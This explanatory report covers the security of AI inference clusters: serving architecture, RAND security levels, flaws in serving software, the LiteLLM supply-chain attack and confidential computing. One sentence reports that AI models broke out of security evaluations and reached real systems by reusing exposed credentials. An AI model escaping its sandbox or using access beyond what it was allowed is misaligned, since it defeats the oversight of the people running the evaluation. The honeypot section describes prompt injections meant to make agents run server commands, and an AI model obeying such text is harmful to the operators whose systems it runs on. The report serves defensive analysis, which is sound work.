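# Security of the infrastructure that runs deployed AI models

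## How a deployed model is served and who can reach it

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce outputs. When someone asks a chatbot a question, or a program calls a model to write code, the model runs on an inference cluster, a group of linked servers fitted with accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks). Users send medical questions and unreleased source code to these clusters, and developers keep working copies of expensive models on them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

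A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its architecture, the order of operations that combines those numbers with an input. Anyone who has both can run the model without its developer. The largest models have between several hundred billion and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Stored as files, these weights take up terabytes. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (three English words make about four tokens), generating its answer one token at a time.

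### The four zones of a cluster

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the most recent official description of such a facility, SP 800-239, as a draft for comment. The draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), adapts a plan first drawn up for scientific supercomputers and divides the data centre into four zones. The access zone is open to outside connections, checks the identity of users and administrators, and takes in their requests. The computing zone behind it contains the accelerators and the fast networks between them. The data storage zone holds model files, datasets and the documents that a model may look up while it answers. Administrators use the management zone to configure the machines, schedule work and watch for intruders.

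The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, the power and cooling systems, the staff and the supply chain to a separate effort, so the draft does not cover attacks that use bribes or drones.

### One request, hop by hop

When a lawyer pastes a contract into a chat application and asks for a summary, the text is unencrypted on the lawyer's device, where any other software with sufficient rights can read it. The application adds the earlier turns of the conversation and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions for how the model should behave. It then encrypts all of this with TLS, the protocol that protects most internet traffic. The telephone company and other carriers can see where the encrypted data is going, how large it is and when it was sent, but not what it contains.

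TLS protects text only between the two ends of a connection, and the far end may not be the company that runs the model. Many developers send their traffic through a gateway, also called a router, which gives them one account for many models. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains that the router ends the client's connection and opens a new one to the provider, holding everything in plaintext in between. TLS therefore can't stop the router from reading or changing the traffic. For a coding agent, a model that works on software by itself, that traffic includes parts of the code base and the commands the model issues for the user's machine to run. The paper cites a survey by Liu and colleagues of 428 commodity routers, in which nine inserted malicious commands of this kind and 18 abused login credentials that passed through them.

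In the access zone, at the edge of the provider's network, a load balancer spreads incoming connections over many machines. The provider's gateway then checks the account, counts tokens, enforces usage limits and picks a server that has the right model loaded. Guo and Tomlinson also place filters for harmful content and sensitive information in the gateway, and these filters need unencrypted text. TLS encryption therefore usually ends at the gateway, and anyone who administers it or can open its logs can read the user's text. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the client encrypts the text for an enclave, a shielded part of a processor, so that the provider's front end forwards the text but cannot decrypt it.

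The request next reaches the serving software, a program such as vLLM or SGLang that runs on a server in the computing zone. It turns the text into tokens and places the request in a batch with others. Batching lowers costs because an accelerator has to move the model's weights from memory into its arithmetic units to produce even one token, and it can serve dozens of users with the same movement. One process therefore handles the lawyer's contract alongside strangers' texts, and a fault in that process can expose all of them. Without an enclave, the administrator of the server's operating system can also read the process's memory, as can the administrator of the hypervisor, the layer that divides one physical machine among several customers.

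The model first processes the entire contract on the accelerator. For each token, it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that it will need again for every later token, so the serving software stores them in a key-value cache. To generate each new token, the accelerator reads both this cache and the model's weights from high-bandwidth memory in the same package. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so accelerators also send partial results to each other over the internal network.

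Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for the scale and performance that inference requires. Some piece of hardware therefore has to hold the prompt, the answer and the weights unencrypted, and the dispute over protection is largely about who can access that hardware.

The answer travels back along the same route, through the output filters and the gateway, and everyone who could read the question can also read the answer. The gateway may have logged both. Providers often keep a key-value cache for a while in case the next request begins with the same words, and Fortune (2026) warned organisations with sensitive documents that the provider may be able to see a temporary cache. Guo and Tomlinson add that if the operator has not properly cleared an accelerator's memory, the next customer may receive remnants of the previous customer's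 data.

Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small processor on the motherboard that runs beneath the operating system and does not handle requests to the model. It has its own network link to the management zone, and administrators use it to restart and repair machines remotely, even when the main system is down. It can change how the server boots and install new firmware, the software built into the hardware. An intruder who takes over the controller can go on to compromise the main system, and malicious firmware survives a reinstallation of the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson cite research by the chip maker Nvidia that found such controllers open to full remote access through insecure interfaces.

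### What changes for the defender after training

A training run is one enormous job whose machines exchange data mostly with each other. A gap analysis of security standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that this internal traffic far exceeds what perimeter defences were designed to monitor. During inference, anyone with an account can send any text they choose into the computing zone at any hour, and the operator's business depends on accepting it. RAND listed this need for constant online availability among the main obstacles to isolating a model. Even its strictest benchmark requires weights to be kept on a fully disconnected network "except for production use".

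Serving a model also increases the number of copies of its weights. RAND treats keeping weights on a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls, but a developer with customers on several continents wants copies near all of them, on whatever chips are available. OpenAI, for instance, announced deals with Broadcom and AMD in October 2025 to supplement its Nvidia chips. In the newsletter post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 concludes that weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data centre that runs them. This reasoning is sound for theft of the weights, since one stolen copy is as good as another, but it doesn't apply to prompts, because a breach at one site exposes only the traffic that site handled.

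Serving a model also means protecting a new kind of data, its users' prompts. Training data may be sensitive, but developers collect it in advance and can screen it, whereas an inference cluster receives whatever its users are working on. Many systems also fetch company documents from a live database and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, so the prompt can contain confidential files even when the user types only a short question.

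### The parties and the four harms

Pattern Labs and Anthropic identify three parties to an inference: the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the provider of the computing service. Each would prefer not to have to trust the other two. NVIDIA describes most current arrangements as a compromise in which developers protect their weights by serving models from the cloud, although business customers would rather process their data in environments they control. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, develops models, rents out servers and designs its own accelerators, while Amazon's Bedrock service hosts models that other companies built.

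Three more parties can reach the system. A third-party gateway reads the traffic that passes through it. The chip maker writes firmware that runs below everything the cloud host installs. The government of the country where the servers are located can force the operator to cooperate or send in the police. RAND warned that model weights will be much harder for developers to secure in countries whose intelligence services target domestic companies.

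These parties, or an intruder who takes the place of one of them, can do four kinds of harm:

- **They can read usage data.** This covers prompts, answers and attached files, and also the records of who sent what and when.
- **They can change the model's behaviour.** An attacker might alter the weights, the system prompt or the serving software, or leave the model alone and rewrite its answers in transit, which *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) identifies as a danger of any router that holds plaintext.
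- **They can copy the weights.** The thief can then run the model without monitoring or restrictions, at a cost that RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens.
- **They can stop the service.** Prompts designed to consume computation can do this, and so can an administrator's console or a bomb. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East, an attack that opens Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

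Guo and Tomlinson call logging queries and answers a key first step against customers who harvest a model's outputs to train an imitation of it. But logging can also increase the harm from espionage, because it gathers in one place the material a spy would most like to read.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The protection a system needs depends on the attacker. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defined five security levels (SL), each as the protection a system needs against the OC class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the classes unchanged.

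| Attacker class | Typical attackers | Rough size of one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
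| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, routine operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The third class includes both syndicates and disgruntled employees. An employee has a far smaller budget but starts with access that a syndicate has to gain, and RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that it would. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

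The levels can sound safer than they are because each class describes a single operation. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a system defeats 19 out of 20 such attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of withstanding ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent.

The scale has since become common vocabulary. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on SL3 and SL5 for a July workshop on data centre security, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels from weights to research know-how. The scale has two limits when applied to inference. First, RAND wrote the original levels for the theft of weights and explicitly excluded the integrity and availability of the model, so an SL4 rating in the 2024 sense implies little about whether outsiders can read prompts or interrupt the service. Second, the upper levels rest on informed judgement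 rather than a record of tested systems, and the experts agreed far less about them than about the lower levels. Their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would suffice against everyone to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

There are three competing views on how to protect inference clusters. The first is that ordinary cloud security (strict access control, monitoring and quick fixes for known flaws) is enough for most purposes if operators apply it thoroughly. The second, which underlies Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, is that users and developers should not have to rely on an operator's claims, because hardware can shield the computation and sign a statement of which code it is running. The third and most demanding, set out in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), is that models the strongest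 states would make a major effort to steal or corrupt should run in purpose-built facilities with very few outside connections.

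## The case that ordinary cloud security is enough if done well

An inference cluster is mostly an ordinary set of networked servers, with web gateways, databases and a lot of open-source Python code. People who break into one usually exploit faults that security staff have handled for decades, such as a service with no password, an internal port open to the internet or a known bug that nobody has fixed. Operators can respond with equally familiar measures. They can install patches quickly, require a login everywhere, separate internal networks from public ones, give every person and program only the access they need (least privilege) and keep logs that somebody reads. On this view, an operator who did all of this thoroughly would stop most real attacks at low cost, without special chips or buildings.

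Wiz takes this position in its report on AI in the cloud, calling AI security "an extension of cloud security". Wiz sells cloud security products, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The published record of flaws and attacks is better evidence, and most of it supports the conclusion too.

### Familiar flaws in serving software

Many serving programs used ZeroMQ, a messaging library, to pass messages between the processes that jointly run a model. They packed the messages with pickle, a Python format that can run the sender's code when the receiver unpacks it. This is tolerable when every sender is trusted, but if the receiving port is open to outsiders and requires no credentials, a stranger can take over the server.

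Oligo Security, a security company, found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. It then found it again in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research program Sarathi-Serve. Developers had copied code from one project to the next, and the vulnerable file in SGLang even began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ, and The Hacker News (2025) reported it that November. Meta had replaced pickle in October 2024, vLLM and Nvidia fixed their programs in May 2025, and Modular followed in June. When Oligo published, Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete. (SGLang also figures in the breach at NEAR AI, which belongs with the evidence on confidential computing.)

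Oligo counted thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some clearly on production inference servers. It demonstrated takeovers of TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but reported no real victims, so ShadowMQ is evidence of exposure rather than damage. Operators who kept these ports on an internal network had already blocked access from the internet, even if their software was unpatched.

Ollama, an open-source program for running models on one's own machines, had a simpler fault. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) describes the publicly catalogued flaw CVE-2026-7482, which lets a remote attacker without an account extract the contents of the server's memory. The flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity and probably affected more than 300,000 servers. The leaked memory may include system prompts, other users' conversations and API keys, which programs use as passwords, according to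 *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) notes that many operators use a documented setting that opens it to the network. Keeping the default would have kept remote attackers out, and version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw.

Operators may have little time to respond once a flaw is public, as happened with LMDeploy, a serving toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory. When a prompt contained a link to an image, LMDeploy fetched the link without checking whether it pointed into the operator's own network, so an outsider could use the server to probe internal systems. GitHub published its advisory on this flaw, CVE-2026-33626, on 21 April 2026. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that 12 hours and 31 minutes later an attacker tried the flaw on a honeypot, a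 decoy server set up to attract attacks. In eight minutes the attacker looked for cloud credentials, databases and administrative interfaces behind the server.

No exploit code was public at the time, but the advisory contained enough detail to write some, and Sysdig thinks language models now speed up that work. The 12-hour figure slightly overstates the attacker's speed, because LMDeploy's own repository had carried a notice since 18 April, three and a half days before the attack. Either interval is too short for an operator who scans for flaws once a month. Sysdig also recommends letting inference servers connect outwards only to model storage and logging systems, and using the newer version of Amazon's credential service, which this kind of flaw cannot query. An operator can take both measures before anyone knows the flaw exists.

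### The poisoned LiteLLM releases of March 2026

LiteLLM is a gateway program, so it holds login keys for every model provider it connects to. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) found it in over a third of the cloud environments Wiz monitors. On 24 March 2026, criminals published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. The attack passed through several organisations, and at nearly every step a cheap, well-known precaution was missing.

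1. **A stolen token.** In late February an automated AI bot exploited a misconfigured workflow in the code repository of Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, and took a privileged access token, according to Integrity360. Workflows that outsiders cannot trigger would have prevented this.
2. **A poisoned scanner.** On 19 March a group called TeamPCP used a stolen token to put malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's automation component, as Akamai recounts. Any project that ran Trivy under one of those labels now ran the group's code. Aqua could have broken the chain by revoking all the access that the February theft had opened up.
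3. **A second stolen token.** LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to scan their own software, and their build system did not pin it, meaning tie it to one fixed and checked version. The poisoned scanner copied the token that allowed LiteLLM to publish releases. LiteLLM's developers themselves say only that they believe the compromise began with Trivy. Pinning to an exact copy would have kept the bad scanner out, and a token that expired within minutes would have been of little use to a thief.
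4. **Two false releases.** At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install packages. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, and Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* explains that its code ran every time Python started on the machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM. The attackers bypassed the project's normal release process, so a rule that a second person must approve each release would have helped only if the registry had enforced it.
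5. **The harvest.** The malware searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and access keys, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Restricting outbound connections would have blocked the transfer, and least privilege would have reduced what there was to steal.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM releases 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. By then the releases had more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts it at about three hours. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports just over 40,000 downloads. PyPI's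 figures deserve the most weight because it ran the servers, but downloads include automated builds, so they are not a direct measure of how many companies were compromised.

PyPI also used the figures to estimate how many users took the basic precaution of naming a particular version to install. LiteLLM is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, so about 258,000 installations would be expected in 152 minutes. The poisoned versions were downloaded 119,000 times, 46 percent of that total, so nearly half of all installations were fetching the newest version and the rest named a particular one. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package with every component fixed at a particular version, were unaffected.

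After the attack, the project rotated its credentials, rebuilt its release system and adopted PyPI's scheme for short-lived publishing tokens. PyPI recommends that users adopt lock files, which record a cryptographic fingerprint of every component so that an altered one will not install. It also recommends a "cooldown" of, say, three days before installing any new release. That would have been more than long enough in this case, but LMDeploy operators needed the new version within hours. PyPI therefore suggests pairing the delay with a tool that recognises security fixes and lets them through at once. Doing ordinary security well takes some judgement, because neither "update immediately" nor "wait" is right as a general rule.

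Luck also played a part. Trend Micro points out that Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the malware because a bug made it launch endless copies of itself, which crashed the machine. Without the bug, it might have run for much longer. Datadog Security Labs advises anyone who installed either release to treat every credential on the machine as stolen, because removing the package does not recover what it has already sent.

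### What attackers do with an exposed AI server

These cases might be unrepresentative, since security companies publicise the most striking ones. Honeypots, which are decoy servers, show more systematically what an exposed server attracts. Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* reports that the research firm GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. In August 2026 Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* described in more detail what attackers did on decoys running LiteLLM, Ollama, Langflow and other AI tools.

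Some attackers exploited two flaws in the part of LiteLLM that connects models to outside tools. One was a login check that let callers in when it failed (CVE-2026-59822), and the other was a test function that ran commands without checking them (CVE-2026-42271). In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the second to its list of flaws under active attack, and outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to its use. Other attackers tried LiteLLM's default administrator key. Once inside, attackers installed programs that mine cryptocurrency, copied the gateway's master key from memory and checked which paid models they could use at the owner's expense. They got in by old methods, although their techniques showed knowledge of AI software, such as hiding a miner in a folder named like those of a coding assistant.

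Hidden instructions to AI agents are a partial exception. Attackers sent text designed to make an agent run a command on its server, and no patch reliably stops a model from following such instructions. Ordinary security still mostly contains the damage through least privilege, because an agent without a tool for running commands cannot run one.

Wiz recommends that operators list every AI tool they run, require authentication, restrict what each tool can reach, watch for odd behaviour such as a model server opening a command line, and patch as if attackers already have the exploit. It also advises treating any AI server exposed to the internet without a login as already compromised. But honeypots are biased toward attackers who scan the internet for easy targets. A spy who wants a particular company's prompts has no reason to touch a decoy, so the honeypot study is good evidence about common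 crime but almost none about espionage.

Wiz's review found that attacks on AI infrastructure were still relatively few in the first half of 2026, though they had roughly doubled from the previous half-year. Supply-chain attacks like the one on LiteLLM rose from about 10 percent to 25 percent of significant incidents, and they hit all kinds of software.

### The controls that NIST recommends

The draft SP 800-239 turns this kind of advice into a list for AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson describe the threats and the remedies in separate chapters, and the table below pairs them.

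| Recommended control | Threat it answers |
|---|---|
| A well-configured gateway with strong authentication, a complete inventory of interfaces and spare capacity | Misuse of accounts, floods of costly requests |
| Filters on prompts and answers, with access rules that depend on context | Prompt injection (text that overrides a model's instructions), large-scale copying of a model's answers |
| Monitoring of access to data and models and of traffic between processes | Theft of data or weights, attacks by one customer on another |
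| "Zero trust": fresh checks on every user, device and program, wherever they are on the network | Stolen credentials, insiders, an intruder's movement from one machine to the next |
| A hardware root of trust, a fixed component that checks software before it runs | Malicious firmware that survives a reinstallation |
| Confidential computing, which processes data inside enclaves | Operators, intruders and operating systems that would otherwise see the data |
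| Human approval of critical actions | Release of a wrong or unapproved model |
| Redundant hardware and automatic recovery | Failures of chips and disks |

Most of the list would suit any large cloud service, which supports the idea that AI needs no separate discipline. But Guo and Tomlinson do not go as far as the view's supporters. They warn that firewalls and private network links often fail against insiders, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks, and they recommend confidential computing alongside zero trust. They describe the advice in their draft as basic, give no costs and report no tests of how well the controls work. Public comment on the draft closed on 25 September 2026.

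### The British judgement of November 2026

The most authoritative statement in favour of the view that ordinary cloud security is enough if done well comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of British intelligence that advises organisations on defence. Its post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about attackers who delegate work to AI agents. The agency saw a "marked" increase in such attacks across sectors, Johnson (2026) reported for CyberScoop in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The NCSC nevertheless judged that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, none of the weaknesses were new, and the tools didn't let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do.

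The agents add thoroughness at low cost. They can find in minutes a forgotten key or an open interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years. This supports the list of remedies but raises the standard for applying them, because an operator who secures 99 servers and forgets one can no longer count on nobody finding it. The agents are also noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools may be stealthier. Its judgement covers organisations in general and does not specifically address inference clusters.

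In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke out of security evaluations by themselves and reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

A week after its November post, the NCSC took a more urgent tone in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) attributes the urgency to two AI models solving the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though its designers had planted no flaw for them to find. The NCSC still gave the conventional advice to expose less to the internet and patch within hours. But patching loses some of its value if attackers can easily find flaws that nobody else knows about, since those flaws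 have no patch. Network separation and least privilege hold up better because they don't depend on anyone knowing the flaw.

### Trusted operators and determined states

Critics of this view point out that every control described so far, apart from confidential computing, leaves the operator in charge. Zero trust verifies an administrator's identity but still lets them do their job, which may include access to a server's memory. Logs can expose misuse afterwards, but the operator keeps them. A customer cannot verify any of this from outside. The same applies to a gateway that alters responses, since it uses access its customers gave it. Guo and Tomlinson call insiders a critical risk and count AI agents among them, because agents now act with a staff member's permissions.

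Supporters of ordinary cloud security can argue that companies already trust cloud hosts with payrolls and medical records, and that contracts, audits and courts hold the hosts accountable. This argument is reasonable when the host and customer are under the same law and the data is of ordinary value. It is weaker when a foreign government can compel the host to cooperate, or when one bribed employee could copy model weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

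Critics also object that good cloud practice was never designed to stop a top state attacker. A team in OC5, RAND's highest class of attacker, can look for unknown flaws, recruit staff and tamper with hardware before delivery. The public record cannot show whether ordinary measures would stop such a team, because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed. The LiteLLM malware nearly went unnoticed, even though it was the work of criminals rather than a state.

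The usual reply is that most deployments do not face such an attacker. A company that runs a freely downloadable model to answer customers' questions has no secret weights, and foreign intelligence services have little interest in its prompts. Such a company is far more likely to suffer a loss from an unpatched gateway than from a tampered chip.

State attacks are not rare, however. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about three quarters had links to states. These incidents were serious enough to reach a national agency and occurred in the sectors that states target most, so the share for all organisations must be much lower. A link to a state doesn't imply a billion-dollar operation. The FBI has warned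 that state-sponsored groups use Artex, an AI attack tool that criminals also use and that the NCSC named as most prominent in its November post. Ordinary controls help against Artex whether a state or a criminal is using it.

One weakness of the reply is that it is based on counting deployments, even though companies sell inference to many customers through a few large shared services. A host that serves 10,000 shops and one defence contractor from the same cluster has to withstand attackers who target the contractor, and the shops' data sits on the same machines.

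## The case for hardware that proves what it is running

A company that rents inference from a well-run cloud host still has to trust the host, and even an honest host can lose control of the data it holds. For example, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in its copyright dispute with the New York Times, according to the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

Supporters of confidential inference want customers to be able to check an enclave's signed statement of its code before sending anything, so that they don't have to trust the host's claims. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes the aim as a technical guarantee that a provider is following its privacy policy. In this description, programmers write the policy into public code, and the hardware's certificate matches that code.

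The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, sets the more modest goal of making spying by the machine's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack" while the program runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt this goal in their design. By this definition, an enclave can be secure enough for a shop's customer emails but too weak for the weights of a leading model.

### Measured boot and the attestation report

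The evidence starts with hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different number, so it works as a fingerprint. In a measured boot, each piece of software takes the fingerprint of the next piece before starting it, from the firmware up to the program that serves the model. A security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM) combines these fingerprints in a register that software can add to but not overwrite:

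new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next component)

The final value depends on every component and on their order. If an operator loads an altered driver, the value changes, and no program loaded afterwards can change it back.

The hardware then puts the values into an attestation report and signs it with a key anchored in the hardware. The report also contains a newly generated public key. Anyone can encrypt data with it, but only the enclave holds the private key that decrypts the data. Without the public key in the report, a dishonest operator could show a genuine report from one machine and collect the data on another.

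The client checks that the signature is genuine, that debugging is switched off and that the fingerprints match those published for code it trusts. A match proves only that a known program is running. Somebody still has to read that program to confirm that it doesn't log prompts or send them elsewhere, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want its source code open to all the parties involved. Seeing the source code isn't enough, because whoever compiles it can add a back door. The best-known remedy is a reproducible build, in which several parties independently compile the same source and compare the results bit for bit.

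Ordinary users rely on their app to compare the fingerprints and on specialists to examine the code behind them. Miller describes public logs that keep old certificates and code changes, so an auditor can later find out what ran on a given day. The logs make it harder for an operator to cheat by briefly running a different version and then restoring the original.

### How the steps protect a prompt

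In the fullest version of the design, the lawyer's contract from the earlier example would travel like this:

1. **Check.** The chat application fetches the attestation report and compares it with the published fingerprints. If they differ, it sends nothing.
2. **Encryption.** The application encrypts the contract with the enclave's public key. Alternatively, it uses a key management service, a system that stores keys and releases them under fixed rules, set to let only this enclave decrypt.
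3. **Forwarding.** The gateway, the load balancer and the host's operating system pass on text they cannot read.
4. **Decryption.** The enclave decrypts the contract and prepares it for the model.
5. **Transfer to the accelerator.** The enclave encrypts the data again for the accelerator, which decrypts it in its own shielded memory and computes the answer.
6. **Reply.** The enclave encrypts the answer with a key that only the lawyer's application can use. The application has to send its half of that key inside the encrypted request. If it travels outside, a gateway can substitute its own key and read the answers, a weakness that Miller describes in one existing service.

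Providers can use enclaves and still build a weaker system. If the provider's front end decrypts the contract and passes it to the enclave, the weights may be well protected, but the provider can read the contract. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that such a system does not provide data confidentiality at all.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a design between these two for the company's own service. The request arrives encrypted, but an API server decrypts it, turns it into tokens and encrypts it again before passing it on. Anthropic calls the security of that server equally important but does not describe it. A user who wants to be sure that Anthropic cannot read the request would also need evidence about the API server.

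### How the steps protect the weights

For weights, the developer does the checking. It encrypts the model before uploading it, so the files can sit in ordinary cloud storage. When a server starts, its enclave sends an attestation report to a key management service. The service verifies the report, encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it to the enclave, which decrypts and loads the weights. This exchange happens when a server loads the model, whereas a prompt needs protection at every request.

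The enclave program contains no secrets. It is a general loader that can run many different models, so outsiders can inspect it without learning anything about the one it will run. The secret is in the encrypted files, and the developer's protection depends on who can get the key from the key service.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service. The cloud host's own key service is the most convenient, but anyone who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account can edit one rule and give themselves the key, and the host could bypass the rules. Running the service on the developer's own machine removes both dangers, but the developer then has to build it securely and connect it over an outside network. If the service runs inside the enclave, the key never leaves it, but this option is the hardest to engineer. RAND's two highest security levels effectively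 require it. For especially dangerous models, the paper also suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

Protecting a model's weights doesn't necessarily protect users' prompts. A developer might use enclaves to keep its model from the cloud host while its own staff can still read what customers write. Anthropic says it aims to protect both, but in its design a keyserver determines which machines are trusted, so users have to rely on whoever runs the keyserver. The company is also exploring having other parties check the code and run independent keyservers. A customer could then withhold the key to its data from any machine it did not accept.

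### The link between processor and accelerator

Enclaves first appeared on ordinary processors, but nearly all inference runs on accelerators, so the protection has to extend across the connection to the accelerator. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, can decrypt data themselves, protect their memory and sign their own attestation reports. The processor and accelerator then exchange only encrypted data.

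Other accelerators lack these features. A designer can attach one to the processor's enclave and block all other programs from using it, but the data crosses the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this approach "is not airtight". Anthropic runs its models on several kinds of chip and has designed its system to compensate for the weaker ones. A small trusted loader runs on a separate virtual machine and decrypts data for the accelerator, while most of the inference software runs outside that machine and has no access to decrypted text. Engineers can change that software often without a new security review. The loader accepts only programs signed by a build server after several engineers have reviewed the code.

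Anthropic acknowledges that the features for sharing encrypted memory between host and accelerator are not yet well established. Until they are, it relies on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisors. The published design therefore reduces the number of people who can reach the data, but Anthropic must still trust the cloud host.

The Pattern Labs paper also treats the accelerator as a single device and excludes the links between accelerators from its scope. Those links carry partial results computed from the user's text, so a working service needs to encrypt or isolate them too.

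### Risks that the designers list themselves

About a quarter of the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper covers ways the design could fail. Some involve parts that the service's builders buy from others. A processor may leak protected memory through timing, a hypervisor bug may let an attacker forge reports, or somebody may tamper with a chip before delivery. Theft of a key that signs attestation reports would be particularly bad, because the thief could produce a flawless report for any software. The paper also covers physical attacks, such as reading memory chips directly.

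Builders can also make mistakes, such as leaving debug mode available, running more software in the enclave than it needs, or giving too many people permission to edit the key service's rules. Retired versions are easy to overlook. An old enclave with a known bug is still genuine, so if the key service keeps accepting its fingerprint, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the bug and receive the keys. Builders have to withdraw an enclave's access as soon as they replace it. According to Miller, intruders got into two private-inference providers, Phala and NEAR AI, in November 2026 through faults in setup and software.

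Even encrypted weights are worth stealing, because a thief can store them and wait for a leaked key or a better way to break the cipher.

Hardware that proves what it is running shifts customers' trust from the operator to the chip maker, the people who audit the code and whoever sets the rules for releasing keys. This helps a customer who fears a curious administrator or a hacked host, but it helps less against a government that can put pressure on the chip maker. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which supply most of the relevant hardware, are all American, so a European customer worried about the US government gains less than one worried about the host's staff.

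### What outsiders can inspect at Apple, Meta and Google

Apple, Meta and Google already run confidential inference for consumers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too large for an iPhone or Mac. Meta's Private Processing serves AI features in WhatsApp, and Google's Private AI Compute does similar work for its phones. All three use a relay run by another company to hide the sender's network address, which makes it harder for an operator to route a particular person's requests to a tampered server.

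The companies differ in how much they let others check:

| Service | Open to outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Software images of production releases, a public log of their fingerprints, source code for some components, tools for running the software on a Mac | The remaining source code and the design of Apple's server chips |
| Meta Private Processing | Fingerprints in a log kept by a third party, program images and source code for some components, as Meta set out in 2025 | The remaining source code |
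| Google Private AI Compute | A description of the design and a review by the security consultancy NCC Group | The source code and the program that runs on the servers |

*OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that proposes an open system for confidential inference, judges Google's promises difficult to verify for this reason. A customer who cannot link a fingerprint to inspectable software has to trust Google and its chosen reviewer, which attestation was meant to avoid. Google's servers may still be as well protected as Apple's.

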